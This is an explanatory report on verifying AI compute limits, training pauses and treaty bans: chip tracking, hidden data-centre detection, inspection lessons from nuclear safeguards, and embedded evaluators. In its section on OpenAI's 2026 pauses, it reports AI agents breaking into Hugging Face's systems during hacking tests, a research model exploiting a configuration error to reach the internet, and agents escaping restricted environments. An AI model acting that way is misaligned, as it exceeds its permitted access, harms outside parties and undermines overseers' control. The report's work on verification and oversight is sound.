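Epoch tripled its coverage in about a year using news reports, permits and satellite images, without any right to inspect. The earlier 15 per cent therefore reflected how much Epoch had catalogued by then, and it did not mean that the other 85 per cent was hidden. Much of what remains is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch hasn't catalogued. It prioritises large sites, and it says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

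Koopmanschap and Barten also call the 20.2 million "chips", although Cottier's figures show that they are H100-equivalents. The difference matters because inspectors count physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so 1,000 missing H100-equivalents could be about 435 missing chips.

The total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest chip designers and relies on revenue figures, company statements and analysts' reports. For most of its 90 per cent ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. Some of the errors should cancel out in the total, but an error of 10 per cent would still be two million H100-equivalents.

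Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips will still have no known owner after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because it is smaller than a plausible error in the total and because it assumes that known owners hide no chips. A company on Epoch's list of owners could still put some of its chips in a building it never declares.

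### Owner, location and use

A verifier needs more than a list of data centre owners. Amazon owns the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch lists Anthropic as its user. An inspector could know all of this and still not know which models Anthropic trained there.

Epoch AI keeps separate databases of compute owners and sites. In September 2026 it added an explorer that estimates how much compute five leading developers use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

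Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on whether they count chips by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from customs records, that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The two estimates use different methods and periods, so subtracting one from the other would not give a valid estimate of smuggling. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, because those chips belong to others and are outside China.

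An export licence mostly concerns who owns the chips and where they are. To enforce a limit on training, the verifier also has to know what those same chips are used for.

### What searchers can find at each size

Epoch recognises an AI data centre from the air by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. It can sometimes estimate the power capacity by counting and measuring the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. In Wisconsin, it at first mistook Microsoft's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

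Smaller sites need less cooling, and below a certain size their equipment looks like everyone else's. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Comparable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
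| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centres, plus other businesses |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses in the US alone |

The data centre counts are probably too low because their source, a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, missed many company-owned and Chinese sites.

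A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because cooling towers are rare on small buildings. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Among a million such buildings, that would still leave 30,000 to check, so a searcher also has to look at the size and layout of the towers.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt boundary on a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. In its test, the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to measure a detection rate, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

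The test also provides little evidence about sites just under the boundary, because the largest site it missed had a third of the boundary's capacity. Some data centres above the boundary still lack the usual signs. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

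A boundary in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give, 10 megawatts can run about 8,000 H100s, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has newer chips, imply about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with those chips would have the computing power of more than 12,000 H100s.

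Electricity records can also help reveal undeclared data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings draw much less at night. Steady demand doesn't identify AI on its own, since cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, and some factories also run around the clock. But an ordinary-looking building with an unusually high electricity bill is a good candidate for inspection. A foreign government can buy satellite images without asking anyone, but it needs the utility's cooperation to see the bills and permission to fly over a site for closer photographs.

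People may notice undeclared computing sites that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their main methods of verification, and consider the first two relatively ready to use. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a hidden site in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 employees, it would be 18 per cent.

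### When the owner tries to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most facilities are detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't deliberately conceal them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. They can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively hides the site, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

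Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little evidence supports the 10,000 figure. It comes from one piece of public research, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't show that smaller ones can't be. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers know about. The effect of concealment is even more uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and the problem of how rival governments would check each other's enforcement.

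Combining detection methods helps less when an owner is careful. If satellite images would reveal 60 per cent of sites of a given size and electricity records would reveal 50 per cent, the two together should reveal 80 per cent, provided they fail independently. But an owner hiding a site will probably try to evade both, so the sites that one method misses are more likely to escape the other.

### Why falling compute needs make the search harder

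Inspectors could miss 10,000 chips, and whether that matters depends on the limit they are enforcing. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above a stated size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden H100s would need to reach such limits at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
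|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 800 years |

Inspectors could tolerate missing a site of 10,000 chips, at least for a few years, if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require them to find sites as small as a single container.

As algorithms improve, the compute limit in a rule meant to cover a particular ability has to fall. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months.

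If the computing power needed for a training job halves every eight months, a job that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 after about 27 months. The low and high ends of the estimated range give 17 and 47 months. A violation that is hard to hide today could therefore be close to the limit of detection in roughly one and a half to four years. The estimate is for training on text, and progress in reinforcement learning may be faster or slower.

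Distributed training makes undeclared computing power harder to find, because several sites that are each too small to notice could train one model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends focusing on tracking chips and their supply chain, with the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about undeclared sites

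The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same problem with uranium and plutonium. Under its standard safeguards agreements, which date from the early 1970s, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors keep accounts of it:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The agency distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Inspectors can establish correctness by weighing and sampling the declared material, but this doesn't establish completeness, because material that was never declared causes no discrepancy in the accounts.

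This weakness became clear in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the complex where they had been checking declared material for years. The agency's member states responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples from the surroundings.

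An agreement on AI would need similar powers. If inspectors could visit only declared data centres, a country could comply with every inspection while breaking the agreement at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. They suggest that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. Plutonium is often a powder or liquid, and some of it sticks to pipes, so a plant's accounts show a small discrepancy even when nothing has been diverted. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers. If a register lists 10,000 and inspectors count 9,990, they can identify the ten that are missing.

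In most other respects, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that a laboratory can analyse years later. In 1992, such analysis suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A chip that trained a forbidden model last year carries no comparable trace. Chips can also switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes without leaving their racks, and businesses use millions of identical ones for harmless purposes.

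The amount that matters is also less stable for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA plans its inspections around fixed quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms and hardware improve, so chip inventories that were accurate enough at the start of an agreement may not be a few years later.

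### How access records supply the total

Verifiers can't find undeclared computing power by checking a declaration alone, so they need a total from another source. The records that governments and companies keep to restrict access to chips can provide one.

Suppose import and delivery records show that a country has received one million H100s. It has re-exported 60,000 and can prove that it scrapped 90,000, so it should have 850,000. Inspectors visit every declared data centre and count 800,000. The other 50,000 could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 30 days, five times the EU's threshold. If the records include serial numbers, inspectors can trace each missing chip to its last known owner and ask where it went.

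Inspectors have to base their total of the chips in a country on deliveries rather than export licences, because hundreds of thousands of the chips that the US licensed for China apparently never arrived. The monthly shipment reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires for some data centres in Malaysia and four other countries are more useful, but inspectors would still need to compare them with a count at the site, since chips can disappear after delivery.

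Factories are the best place to start counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory itself. A verifier could compare the number of finished chips with the supply of parts. Secret factories aren't a realistic source of frontier chips at present because they would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

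Records that begin at the factory only cover chips made after the system starts. The verifier would have to reconstruct the existing stock from old invoices and customs files, and chips that smugglers moved under false descriptions would be missing or listed in the wrong country. But once the verifier tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could no longer grow. At the 15 per cent retirement rate assumed earlier, 100,000 hidden chips would shrink to about 52,000 in four years. If the compute needed for a given task halved every eight months, those 52,000 could then do work that would have taken more than three million chips at the start.

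## Confirming a pause or a treaty limit

A developer that stops a training run keeps its chips, engineers and checkpoints, so it can start again within hours. Anyone relying on the pause has to know which chips the developer controls and what those chips are computing. A government that relies on a rival's promise to limit training needs the same information for a whole country.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted in 2026

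In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by stopping several kinds of work. It gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement about its next flagship model. It stopped work again after a second incident in September.

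| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Inference by frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | Job by job; many jobs were still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
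| Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models (September incident) | 1 October, after 11 days |

The summer measures slowed OpenAI's training without ending it. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations, and it wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

The September pause was shorter but apparently broader. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had AI agents attack its defences. Some escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet, partly through software flaws OpenAI hadn't known about, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training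 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks an outsider with no other source of information couldn't tell that the pause was over.

There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI stopped the work it listed, since it needed the time for repairs. A pause meant to reassure a competitor or a rival state would deserve more suspicion, because the company would gain by secretly continuing the work.

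### Stopping a job and proving that it stopped

Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the job. But all the evidence that they paused it stays in OpenAI's own systems.

The wording of a pause also affects how easily anyone can check it. OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models "intended for deployment". Training a model for release can use the same chips, software and power as training an experimental one, so only someone who knew the company's plans could tell which had stopped.

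A broader promise is easier to check. Suppose a company with 50,000 H100s at one site promises to do no training there for 30 days. Its announcement is the weakest evidence that training has stopped, but regulators can hold the company to it, and an employee who sees training continue can report the violation.

An embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company, can compare the announcement with the company's systems. They could inspect the software that assigns chips to jobs, check whether the run has saved any new checkpoints, and question the engineers. These checks would expose a careless lie, but they might not reveal that the company had moved the run to chips rented in another country. An evaluator who leaves after a week also can't vouch for the other three weeks.

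Logs can cover the days when no evaluator is there. A complete log for this site would account for 36 million chip-hours and list the job that used each one. Because the company writes the log, a verifier would want a daily hash of it to guard against later editing, and would re-run a sample of the jobs. Logs can also be too long for people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

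A verifier with its own power meter doesn't have to rely on the company's records. 50,000 H100s draw about 62 megawatts when busy, excluding cooling, and far less when idle. But a company that has paused training will probably use the freed chips to serve customers, which keeps the power draw high. The verifier then has to work out from external signs what the chips are doing. This is hardest for reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused.

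The most convincing evidence of a pause is a cluster with no power. An inspector can seal the switches, point a camera at them and check that the power meter reads zero, without seeing any code. Someone has to keep watching, because the company could restore the power at any time. This is also the most expensive method, since the company can't use the chips for anything else, and inspectors learn nothing about chips at other sites.

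### What became of the promised evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

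Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

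Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

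Redaction greatly affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. The report gave METR's main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to tell readers about the removal.

METR had less freedom in an earlier review at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the two nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The visit probably overlapped with OpenAI's two-week pause, but the researchers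 were there to test its monitoring system, not to confirm that training had stopped. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

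Depending on their task, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code and training data. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee studying the same questions could presumably talk to any colleague.

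Both companies link these arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The voluntary accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC reports that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to.

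None of the assignments announced so far is to confirm a pause, but METR's team at Anthropic could probably do it. Compute and training records would show whether a run had stopped, but Anthropic says it can't publish this information because it is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who had seen the records could keep them secret and publish only that the run didn't resume between two dates. The public would have to trust the evaluator, which is easier if the company doesn't choose or pay the evaluator.

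### A treaty that bans large training runs

A pause by one company, or even one country, may not last long if others carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

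Scher and his co-authors, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would aim to include every country. The coalition would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it could be built safely. They think this could take decades.

The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. People could still use existing models, including those above the limit.

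The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Sixteen chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The hardware limit therefore helps enforce the ban fairly well but does little to enforce the approval rule, because someone with 16 chips in an office could train a model that needs approval and no inspector would be monitoring them.

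Better algorithms would also weaken the ban. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then in two years 16 H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, in under eight months. Scher and colleagues would slow this by restricting research that contributes to frontier AI or endangers verification. A power meter can't detect a new algorithm, so they would enforce the research rules partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

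Member states would locate existing chips, gather them in monitored sites and track new ones from production onward. Export controls would keep chips and chip-making equipment from anyone outside the agreement. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a clause in the draft that requires operators to power down any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors to check continuously that it stays off. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and the inspectors are satisfied that 9,000 of them serve an existing chatbot but can't identify the software on the rest. The chatbot could keep running, but the other 1,000 chips would have to stay off until the operator could show what they do.

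### Letting more work continue

Baker and colleagues describe how states could verify less drastic rules. In one of their examples, developers would have to test how much each new frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, they would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely. A developer could keep training larger models under such a rule. The checks would apply only to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so someone with 16 chips, or even a few hundred, would not be inspected.

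The scheme would have six sources of evidence, which Baker and colleagues call layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the six largely independent and believe that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The independence of whistleblower programmes and interviews is doubtful, though, because a government that fills a secret project with loyal staff weakens both.

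The main argument for shutdown is that it is simple to verify, since an inspector can see that a chip has no power without understanding its software. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that complete shutdown would remain reliable even when monitoring left some doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Scher and colleagues doubt that a rule based on testing could work for superintelligence, since nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system safe. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

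Supporters of verified use want to keep the benefits that better models could bring to medicine, education and research. They also think states are more likely to accept rules that let useful work continue. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that reliable checks would increase political support. But the approach depends on having the right rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might prove a model scored below a test's limit without anyone knowing whether the test measured the real danger.

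In practice the two proposals overlap. Scher and colleagues would let existing models run, so their inspectors also need a reliable way to tell inference from training. Their plan would allow more uses as tamper-resistant checks inside the chips improve. The proposals differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is unclear. A shutdown rule will stop some harmless work, while a more permissive rule will let some forbidden work through. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the forbidden model would be, and better inspection wouldn't settle that question.

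### Cost, secrecy and control

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI systems and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They value 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's worldwide count would be worth about $630 billion, although newer chips probably provide the same speed for less. Most of these chips could keep running existing models, so the larger loss would be the future models their owners bought them to train. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think the race towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

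Verifying how compute is used also takes compute on an ongoing basis. OpenAI estimates that the system it uses to monitor its own models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. A treaty system would look for violations instead, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much compute it would need.

Sovereignty is a harder problem, because inspectors would have to enter buildings that hold a country's most valuable software and perhaps its military secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit what inspectors learn by using devices that both sides have vetted and that report only whether the operator followed the rules. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of leaks, and would let the United States and China each do its own verification so that neither has to trust the other's findings. Rival governments would probably share much less with each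 other than Anthropic shared with METR. Both organizations are American and Anthropic invited METR in, but it still redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Both proposals could also give a few people too much power. An Executive Council would govern the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. Its first members would be the United States and China, so at first those two governments could change the rules for other countries, though the council could admit more members. Gathering chips in a few monitored sites makes them easier to shut down, but also easier to seize or misuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control but consider it smaller than the risk on the current path. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would guard against abuse but could let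 one government block action against itself.

### What inspectors could use today

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but see no political will to do so. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so inspectors would at first rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

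Whistleblower programmes and interviews work only if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an inspector who interviewed them would probably learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

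Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, would mean fewer governments have to agree. The same 2024 report estimates that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. Until such devices work, a strict treaty would need more intrusive inspections or more chips switched off.

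Baker and colleagues call for funding, pilot projects and attempts to defeat the proposed methods, and suggest that companies could volunteer for the pilots. The next pause at a laboratory would be a good opportunity for a pilot. A company that had already decided to stop a run could let an outside team install power meters and compare the readings with the company's logs. The company could also secretly restart a small job to see whether the team noticed.
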